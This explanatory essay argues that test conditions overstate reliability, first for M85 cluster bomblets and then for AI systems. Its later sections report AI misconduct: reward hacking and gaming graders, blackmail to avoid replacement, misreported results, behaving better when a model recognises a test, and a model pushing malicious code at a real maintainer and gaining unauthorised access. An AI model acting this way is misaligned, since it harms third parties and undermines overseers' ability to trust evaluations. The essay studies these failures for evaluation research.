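The illustration shows how soft ground could raise a 1% failure rate to 10%, but the ground in south Lebanon was mostly hard. King and colleagues call the conditions there favourable overall, with well-stored ammunition, good weather and little vegetation. The failure rate was 9.7% at the stony site CBU 804, not far below the 11.6% in the olive groves at CBU 805.

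The condition of the duds gives a better idea of what went wrong. In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed. In Norway, nine of 104 were. If only the main fuze had done worse in Lebanon, as in the 10% case in the table, about nine in ten of the duds would have been armed.

If 10.7% of the bomblets failed in Lebanon, the half of those duds that were not fully armed amount to about 5% of all the bomblets released. The figure in Norway was 1.0%, so arming failed about five times as often in Lebanon. The armed duds make up about another 5%, compared with 0.1% in Norway. Even if the backup never worked in Lebanon, the main fuze must have failed in more than 5% of the bomblets that armed, roughly 15 times its failure rate on the range. If the backup worked 74% of the time, the main fuze must have failed in about 22% of the armed bomblets.

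These figures are rough because the proportion of armed duds is approximate. Some duds found armed may also have landed unarmed, since tests with inert bomblets showed that a blow can arm a dud after it has landed. But both stages would still have done worse than in Norway unless the true proportions were very different.

The manufacturer's figure of 0.06% for armed duds may well have been an honest result for a good test range, since it is not far from the 0.1% that the Norwegians measured independently. In Lebanon the corresponding rate was around 5%.

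Several differences between test and field conditions could have made the bomblets look more reliable. High firing charges would mainly have damaged bomblets before they armed. Slopes and trees can keep a bomblet from striking properly, and clearance teams found many caught in Lebanon's olive trees. Older burning material would have weakened the backup. Since nobody varied these conditions one at a time, the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

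### Why armies did not simply test realistically

Armies could fire their test shells into mud, snow and woodland. Kenneth Israel's task force made a similar recommendation, that the US military test its munitions in a broad range of environments that resemble real use. Springer said at Montreux, however, that tests "cannot economically consider all use conditions". When another participant asked Marti whether Swiss test results would hold on a battlefield, he replied that Switzerland tried to recreate a variety of situations. He gave temperature and vibration as examples, but neither affects how hard a bomblet lands.

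King and colleagues add two practical objections. Searchers must find every dud after a test for the failure rate to mean anything. That is manageable on bare gravel, but in deep snow, mud or thick vegetation they may have to dig for live explosives, which is slow and dangerous. Searchers also have more duds to find when the bomblets perform worse.

The number of possible combinations of conditions is another obstacle. An army that wanted to test five kinds of ground, three firing charges, three ages of ammunition and three temperatures would face 135 combinations. Repeating the Norwegian trial for each would take 25,920 shells, nearly half of the 53,000 cluster shells Norway owned.

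This is a strong argument against certifying a 1% failure rate for every condition, but a weaker one against realistic testing altogether, because a small test can reveal a large problem. Ten shells fired into mud would leave about five duds at the Norwegian failure rate and about 49 at a rate of 10%. A trial of that size could not prove that a bomblet was reliable, but it could have shown an army that the figure from the gravel range did not apply to mud.

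Adding one realistic feature to a test can also give false reassurance. In 1999 the Norwegians planted spruce trees on the test field at Hjerkinn and fired bomblets at them. They recorded no bomblets caught in the branches and concluded that vegetation had no effect on the failure rate. King and colleagues point out that spruce foliage differs greatly from that of the olive trees in Lebanon. The trial was sound evidence about spruces on a gravel field, but not about vegetation in general.

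Learning much more about the backup on the same range would have taken a far larger trial. The main fuze failed about once in every 270 bomblets, so observing the backup 350 times instead of 35 would have taken about 94,000 bomblets. When testers can observe a backup only if the main mechanism happens to fail, they learn less about the backup the more reliable the main mechanism is under test. They can get around this by making the main mechanism fail on purpose, or by choosing conditions in which it often fails. Otherwise they won't find out how well the backup works until the main mechanism starts to fail in large numbers in the field.

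## Which test conditions make AI systems look more reliable?

People who test AI systems usually choose clear questions, ask each one once and have a program grade the answers. They often test the model alone, without customers or the filters used in the finished product. These choices make tests cheap and easy for others to repeat, but they can also raise the score.

### Tidy inputs and messy ones

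A model trained on one set of examples may do worse on examples from elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this change in the inputs. Such a shift changes the share of each condition in the formula for the overall failure rate, or adds conditions the test never covered.

According to the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, its researchers Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray argue in the journal PLOS Biology that image-recognition models for wildlife work reliably where developers trained them, but that this rarely carries over to new locations. O'Shea-Wheller gives the example of a model that learned to recognise cats from stock photographs. It will do well on other stock photographs of cats, but that is little evidence that it can find cats in the wild.

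Developers often test an image-recognition model on a random sample of the photographs they have collected and train it on the rest. The test photographs then share cameras, backgrounds and lighting with the training photographs, which can make the model look more reliable than it will be in the field. For example, a camera strapped to a tree takes thousands of pictures of the same clearing, and a model can learn to associate the clearing with the deer that live there. That association helps the model identify deer in the test photographs but fails at a new site.

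The Exeter argument rests on examples, but an older benchmark, *WILDS*, measured the effect. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a model on photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, then tested it on new photographs from the same cameras and on photographs from 48 others. The share of correct answers was about 76% on the familiar cameras and 72% on the others. A score that gives every species equal weight fell much further, from 47 to 31 out of 100. Common animals and empty frames make up most of the photographs, so a model can keep most of its overall accuracy while getting much worse at identifying the rare species that a conservation survey may be meant to find.

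The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

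Today's language models learn from far more varied material than either of those systems, so a new location or hospital may affect them less. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that AI agents performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. Its three additional experiments, on somewhat more realistic tasks, showed little evidence of slower progress. If that holds more widely, performance in the field trails test scores but rises with them, and a failure seen in the field last year may no longer occur.

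O'Shea-Wheller concludes that the only reliable way to learn how well a model will work is to test it in its specific use. This is good advice for buyers, but general benchmarks can still be informative. Tests can rank two systems correctly even when they overstate the reliability of both, as they did for the M85 and its predecessors.

### One try and many

A system that scores 97% may always fail on the same 3% of questions, or it may fail on any question 3% of the time. A test that asks each question once cannot distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't show whether a user who gets a correct answer can expect another when repeating the question.

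*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, put the questions to 18 models several times.

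The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to solve every task. When they had to answer every version in a family of questions correctly on every attempt, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. The average was 85.8%, which means they made at least one error in about one family in seven. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

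These figures probably overstate how often the models get easy questions wrong in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers thought such a failure would look absurd. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than with text. A company that uses a model only to sort written complaints should expect a smaller gap.

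Consistency matters most when a job has many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, one wrong step ruins the job, and the steps fail independently. Its chance of completing a 20-step job is 0.97^20, or about 54%. To finish 95% of 20-step jobs, it could fail only about one step in 390.

Real steps are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 54%. In every row of the table below, an agent gets an average of 97% of steps right at the first attempt.

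| How the failures occur | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step has the same 3% risk, independently | 54% |
| Nineteen steps succeed 99% of the time and one hard step 59% of the time | 49% |
| Every step has a 3% risk, but the agent notices and repairs half its errors | 74% |
| The agent fails every step of 3% of jobs and no step of the others | 97% |

The last row resembles a coding agent that cannot work with one programming language but is dependable in all the others. Its failures are concentrated in the jobs that use that language, so they spoil few jobs. The second row resembles an agent that must log in to an awkward website once in every job. Averaging across all its steps hides how often the login fails, even though a failed login can spoil the whole job.

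Testing steps one at a time also gives the agent a clean start on each step. In a real job, the twelfth step builds on the result of the eleventh, including any unnoticed mistakes, so the 97% itself may fall as the job goes on. Kelly and colleagues limited their benchmark to single questions to exclude the effects of tools and other software. Their 85.8% therefore can't be used to predict how reliable agents will be, but it does show that a system can score well on one try and still be quite inconsistent.

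### A model alone and a model with people

Medical benchmarks typically give a model a complete description of a case, written by someone who knows which details matter. Patients have to describe their own cases without that knowledge, and then decide what to do with the answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured how much of language models' clinical knowledge is lost when people use them (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten prepared by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

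| | Model tested alone | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either measure than people who didn't. The transcripts suggest that some participants didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and that some left a relevant condition the model had mentioned out of their final answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, as developers sometimes do to save money. Neither these simulations nor standard medical benchmarks predicted the failures with real people.

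The study is a limited guide to current products. The participants were acting out a scenario and had no symptoms of their own, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model may ask better questions before it answers, which would recover some of the missing information. But the random assignment makes the main finding hard to dismiss. The same models that nearly always identified a relevant condition on their own gave these users no measurable advantage.

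Benchmarks can also understate how useful a system will be. *Position*, a paper on clinical AI from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that many health systems with strong accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have benefited patients. A moderately accurate warning that reaches a nurse in time to act may help more than a very accurate one that arrives after the doctor has started treatment. The paper concludes that hospitals should use benchmarks only to find promising candidates, and should justify deployment with prospective studies, which follow a system in use.

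That rule makes sense where a wrong decision can injure someone, but for a tool that drafts routine letters, such a trial could cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

### Automatic marks and human acceptance

An automatic grader can mark thousands of answers in minutes, but it checks only what someone specified in advance. Programming is useful for studying the consequences because both an automatic mark and a human decision are available for the same piece of work.

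SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent proposes a change to the code, and a program runs tests on the result. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept ("merge") a proposed change, called a pull request or PR. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models were released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025.

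The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the best result anyone could expect and scaled the other figures to match, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this allowance, the acceptance rate was still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Without the allowance, the gap was 35 points.

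Maintainers rejected some changes for style, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, and those rejections may reflect personal taste. Other rejected changes had passed the tests even though they did not fix the reported problem or broke something else.

The adjustment for noisy reviewers is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes. If the maintainers accepted 32 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for their acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The model in the example, with 34% accepted, could then have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins. Even at the low end of the interval, though, the models' adjusted scores are well below their automatic scores.

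The review favoured the AI changes by overlooking missing tests, which the maintainers would normally require, but it also gave the agents only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a change after criticism. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. It adds that the gap makes one of its earlier findings slightly less surprising. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

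Automatic marking can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a real software change check for that change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have mattered little in the maintainers' study. They looked at changes that the marking program had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, and a benchmark without such screening could understate what models can do.

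All five models in that comparison are now more than a year old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has judged much newer models by an employer's standard. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt, with no human help.

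In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Even with many examples of the house style, Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read easily. On every task, the models' work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the standard for an employee's work either, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

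A model can score 65% without producing any acceptable results, because the score gives credit for each requirement met, while an employer needs all the important ones met at once. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, only 36% of its reports will meet all 20. For the same reason, as the score rises steadily, what an employer can delegate can change little at first, then rapidly once the score is close to 100%.

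The choice of tasks makes the overall result look worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail. Eleven tasks from a single employer are also a small sample. The comparison is still useful because the people who judged the work would have had to use it.

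### The model and the product

Published evaluations usually test a model, the fixed set of numbers produced by training, but customers use a product built around it. The provider adds standing instructions that customers do not see, filters that screen requests and answers, and sometimes rules that send different requests to different models. The provider can change any of these after the evaluation.

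*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another ICML 2026 paper, examined whether outsiders can link the model being served to the one that was evaluated. It reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them, to see whether each provider identified the exact version it evaluated, showed users which version was answering them, and explained which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all three.

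Four small experiments in the same paper found that behaviour varied. Responses depended on which company hosted the model DeepSeek V3 and, within one service, on the user's language. Another experiment repeated the same prompts over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and the responses still changed. The fourth found that systems sometimes redirect a user to something safer without openly refusing, which a test that counts only refusals could misclassify.

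Outsiders cannot tell whether an update, a filter or something else caused these differences. The audit shows only that nobody can confirm from public information that a published safety result applies to the system customers now use. It does not establish that the products were less safe than the evaluated models, because an added filter may well improve safety. Providers may also keep fuller private records.

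*Silent Updates* (2026) found no firm link between the safety results that AI providers publish and the model behind a given name. Google's cloud service, for instance, offers a name for its Gemini models that always points to the latest stable version. A business that tested its software under that name in March could be using a different model in June without having changed any code. A lack of testing does not seem to explain why reliability is overstated, since the paper also found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results, six compare successive versions, and six carry out substantial new evaluations for major releases.

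A newer model is usually better on average, but the average may hide new failures. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) draws on research by Echterhoff and colleagues into "negative flips", tasks that an old version handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Suppose the old version solves 90 of 100 tasks, and an update fixes six failures but breaks three other tasks. The score rises to 93, but a business that relies on one of the three broken tasks now has a faulty system. The paper recommends that businesses keep their own tests for the risks that concern them and rerun those tests whenever a provider changes the model.

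Such changes at least happen in separate steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would go on learning from their users. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it, so an evaluation remains valid until the next update. If a coding assistant adjusted its weights after every conversation, there would be no such period of validity. Users who object to a refusal are often professionals with a legitimate reason, and the assistant might gradually learn to comply when users object. The safety result from before release would then no longer describe the model in use.

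When the article appeared in January 2026, leading models did not yet learn this way on a large scale, so its scenarios are reasoned predictions. They still show that today's evaluations rely on the assumption that the weights stay the same between testing and use.

### Human review and filters as backups

Many AI systems have backups, such as a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Such a filter can go almost untested even in a large trial, as the M85's self-destruct device did. If a model gives one harmful answer per 1,000 test requests, a test with 10,000 requests would produce only about ten harmful answers for the filter to catch.

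AI developers can test a filter by deliberately sending it harmful material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports an Anthropic test in which a Claude model faced 10,000 artificial attempts to extract forbidden information. Without filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered system in February 2025, and within a week four participants had got past all eight levels of the challenge. Both results can be right, because the 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined person keeps searching for a kind of attack that works and then uses only that.

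Some filters have had serious tests, at least from their own makers. But providers do not publicly tie their results to the systems they serve, so it is less clear how well those tests describe the filters customers encounter. The variation between languages is a particular concern because a shortage of training material in a language could weaken both the model's own refusals and the filter behind it, causing a common-cause failure. The audit could not separate the filter's effect from the model's, so it did not establish that this happened.

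More harmful answers can reach users when a model and its filter tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of risky requests, and a filter catches 90% of those answers. Users would see harmful answers to 0.1% of risky requests. If half of the harmful answers were in languages where the filter caught only 20%, and it still caught 90% of the rest, the figure would be 0.45%, more than four times as high. A test in English alone would not reveal the increase.

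The evidence on human review is mixed. The maintainers in the programming study stopped many faulty changes that had passed the automatic tests, so review added protection. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, which makes it doubtful that two reviewers would catch the same faults. Nobody had an independent record of which changes were faulty, so the number they let through is unknown. The maintainers were also experts, paid by the hour with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. A busy employee who has approved the last 50 outputs without finding a problem may check the next one less carefully.

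Reviewers are most likely to miss errors that look like good work. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to object, because finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup. Murray describes the same danger in wildlife identification, where a model can be wrong and still appear very confident. When a model presents a wrong answer confidently, the reviewer can fail along with the model, much as a faulty detonator disabled both of the bomblet's fuzes.

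The Oxford experiment shows what may happen when the reviewer is an ordinary member of the public. Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are the last check on its advice, but they ask because they do not know the answer. A company that relies on its users to notice mistakes would need to measure how often they do, by planting realistic errors among correct answers and testing people who have the same knowledge and time as its customers.

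## What changes when an AI system can recognise or has learned the test?

Some products respond to the test itself, so a laboratory can measure them accurately and still learn little about how they perform in use. A bomblet, by contrast, cannot detect whether it is falling on a test range or a battlefield, so its failure rate changes only when something physical changes, such as the ground or the firing charge.

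### A car that detected its test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. In this test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls at full strength. On the road, it weakened them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

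*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit on laboratory rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the excess. Three cars are a small sample, but the cause turned out to be software that Volkswagen had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

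Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule on purpose. The company admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that they had concluded they could not meet the American limit with a diesel car that enough customers would buy. People inside the company therefore knew about the rule, and it had a definite place in the software, where outside researchers later found it.

A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without its developer intending it, because the training material contains both. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, so there may be no line of code that makes the distinction and no engineer who knows about it.

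Three things can lower an AI system's measured failure rate without making it fail less in use. Test questions may have been in its training data, its training may have rewarded passing tests more than doing the work, or it may recognise a test while taking it.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that test items, often with their answers, were in the material used to train the model. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. It will score 76%, a measured failure rate of 24%, but will still fail on 30% of the new questions customers ask.

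Models can learn the answers to SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose automatic marks METR compared with maintainers' decisions, because its problems and solutions are public. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of a bug report, but not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on reports from projects outside the benchmark.

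The 23-point difference does not measure how much contamination raised the benchmark scores, because the projects in SWE-bench are famous and a model could have learned how their files are organised without ever seeing the benchmark's problems. That knowledge would still be little help to a company with private code. Stronger evidence of contamination came in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* that every leading model it had tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks.

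Testing models on new questions of the same difficulty measures the effect more directly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on a popular benchmark with their scores on new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Contamination can therefore be widespread and still account for only a small part of a good model's score.

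### Training that rewards a pass

Training can distort test results even if no test questions leak. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This includes any shortcut that scores as well as doing the task as intended.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in a model they were training on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). The model discovered that it could end the marking program before the tests had run, and the program would record a pass. The model came to do this across the training tasks, until the researchers fixed the fault.

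*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the same tendency in finished models. It altered programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. An honest solution would fail, so every pass meant that the model had disregarded its instructions to satisfy the tests. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. That figure does not estimate how often it cheats on ordinary tasks, where it can pass honestly.

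How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set. One likely reason is that the model could read the scoring program in the first set. Customers' jobs seldom come with such a program, so skill at satisfying one lowers a model's failure rate in tests but not in the field.

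### Recognising a test while taking it

Evaluation awareness requires a model to tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this by asking them to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the hospital sepsis model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

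Developers also count how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that models showed far more evaluation awareness in traditional tests than in real traffic.

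Such counts miss any recognition that the model does not put into words. In one set of tests from 2026, described below, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered 45% of the time that it was a test of its conduct. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them.

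Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because whatever led the model to its conclusion could also have affected its decision to blackmail.

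Two later experiments altered models' awareness of being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training o3 against covert rule-breaking cut its rate in tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested. When the researchers altered models' written reasoning, the models covertly broke rules less often if the reasoning included recognition of a test and more often if it did not. Anthropic weakened signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising artificial scenarios, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained part of the model's good results, but not its whole improvement over earlier models.

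### An attack that continued when the target was real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came across a harder case by accident while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

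The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people install. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise, so it might have attacked only because it wrongly believed this.

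AISI tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that called the maintainer simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. They ran 25 replays for each number of clarifications they tried.

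Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered, after only about four clarifications, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

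Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the attacks came from "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whichever conclusion lets it finish the task, rather than from a simple mistake, since correcting a mistake should have stopped them. For instance, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be artificial because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suggest that training rewarded finishing tasks whether or not the reasoning was sound. Their evidence is indirect, since they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

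A false belief that the world is simulated can also cause failures in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI has found signs of such a belief in 0.76% of its internal use of a model.

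### Two explanations for the newer models' results

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
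| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Better training could explain the drop, and the reasons in the table fit that explanation, but the newer models may instead have become better at spotting this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about the cause.

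Recognition alone could produce such a drop. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 5% of situations it thinks are real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured failure rate is 2.75%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 0.7%, but users of either version would see a failure rate of about 5%.

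Other results suggest that some of the improvement is real but that the rates near zero are poor forecasts. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic replayed its own incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31% to 33% in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's replay of the July incident, both models often continued the attack in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that it would harm real people. These replays counted somewhat different actions from the 100 exercises, and AISI's began with an attack already under way. Even so, models that tried to deliver an attack in at most 1% of one set of tests often took harmful actions in another.

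Opus 5.5 did not attack in AISI's replay either. After reading its transcripts, the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected a test. The 0% for GPT-5.5 is also not very reassuring, because that model mostly held back when it ran into practical obstacles, which an easier target might not present.

GPT-6 Astra's measured failure rate of 32% could be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought real people could be hurt. A model can therefore fail more often in a test when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, though it can fail less often when it suspects that someone is judging its conduct.

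### Why a clean record cannot certify a system

A theorem presented at ICML 2026 explains why test transcripts alone could not settle the matter. *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu) considers an auditor who sees only what a system does and must decide whether its risk in use is below some limit.

A history is everything a system has seen and done up to a given point. Real use includes histories that the auditor's tests never reach. Suppose one system is safe everywhere, while another behaves identically in every history the tests can reach but fails in a dangerous group of histories outside them. Both systems produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities, so any rule based on those transcripts will pass the unsafe system as often as the safe one, however many times the tests are repeated.

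More trials help if the tests occasionally reach B. If each independent trial reaches B with probability e, the chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of reaching B at least once, the auditor needs about 3/e trials, which is about 300 if e is one in 100 and 30,000 if it is one in 10,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formula that n must be at least ln(1/η)/e, where η is the chance of missing B that the auditor will accept.

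Suppose that e is one in 10,000, but that customers reach B in one use out of ten, and the system always fails there. Its failure rate in use is then at least 10%. An auditor who runs 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of never reaching B, and so of seeing none of these failures. By Srivastava's lower bound, any method of estimating the risk from those trials, however sophisticated, will have an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points for some system of this kind.

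For a system that recognises tests, B consists of the situations it takes for real use, and e is the share of test trials it takes for real use. More realistic tests raise e, so fewer trials are needed. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real deployment. In Volkswagen's case, e was zero on the rollers and close to one on the road, so a few drives revealed excess emissions that laboratory tests would have missed however many were run.

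The proof makes strong assumptions: the auditor has no evidence from inside the system, the set of tests is fixed, and nothing known about the system rules out the unsafe twin. The twin is logically possible, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces one, or how likely that is. It also does not give the size of e for any real test, which an auditor usually cannot measure without already knowing where B lies.

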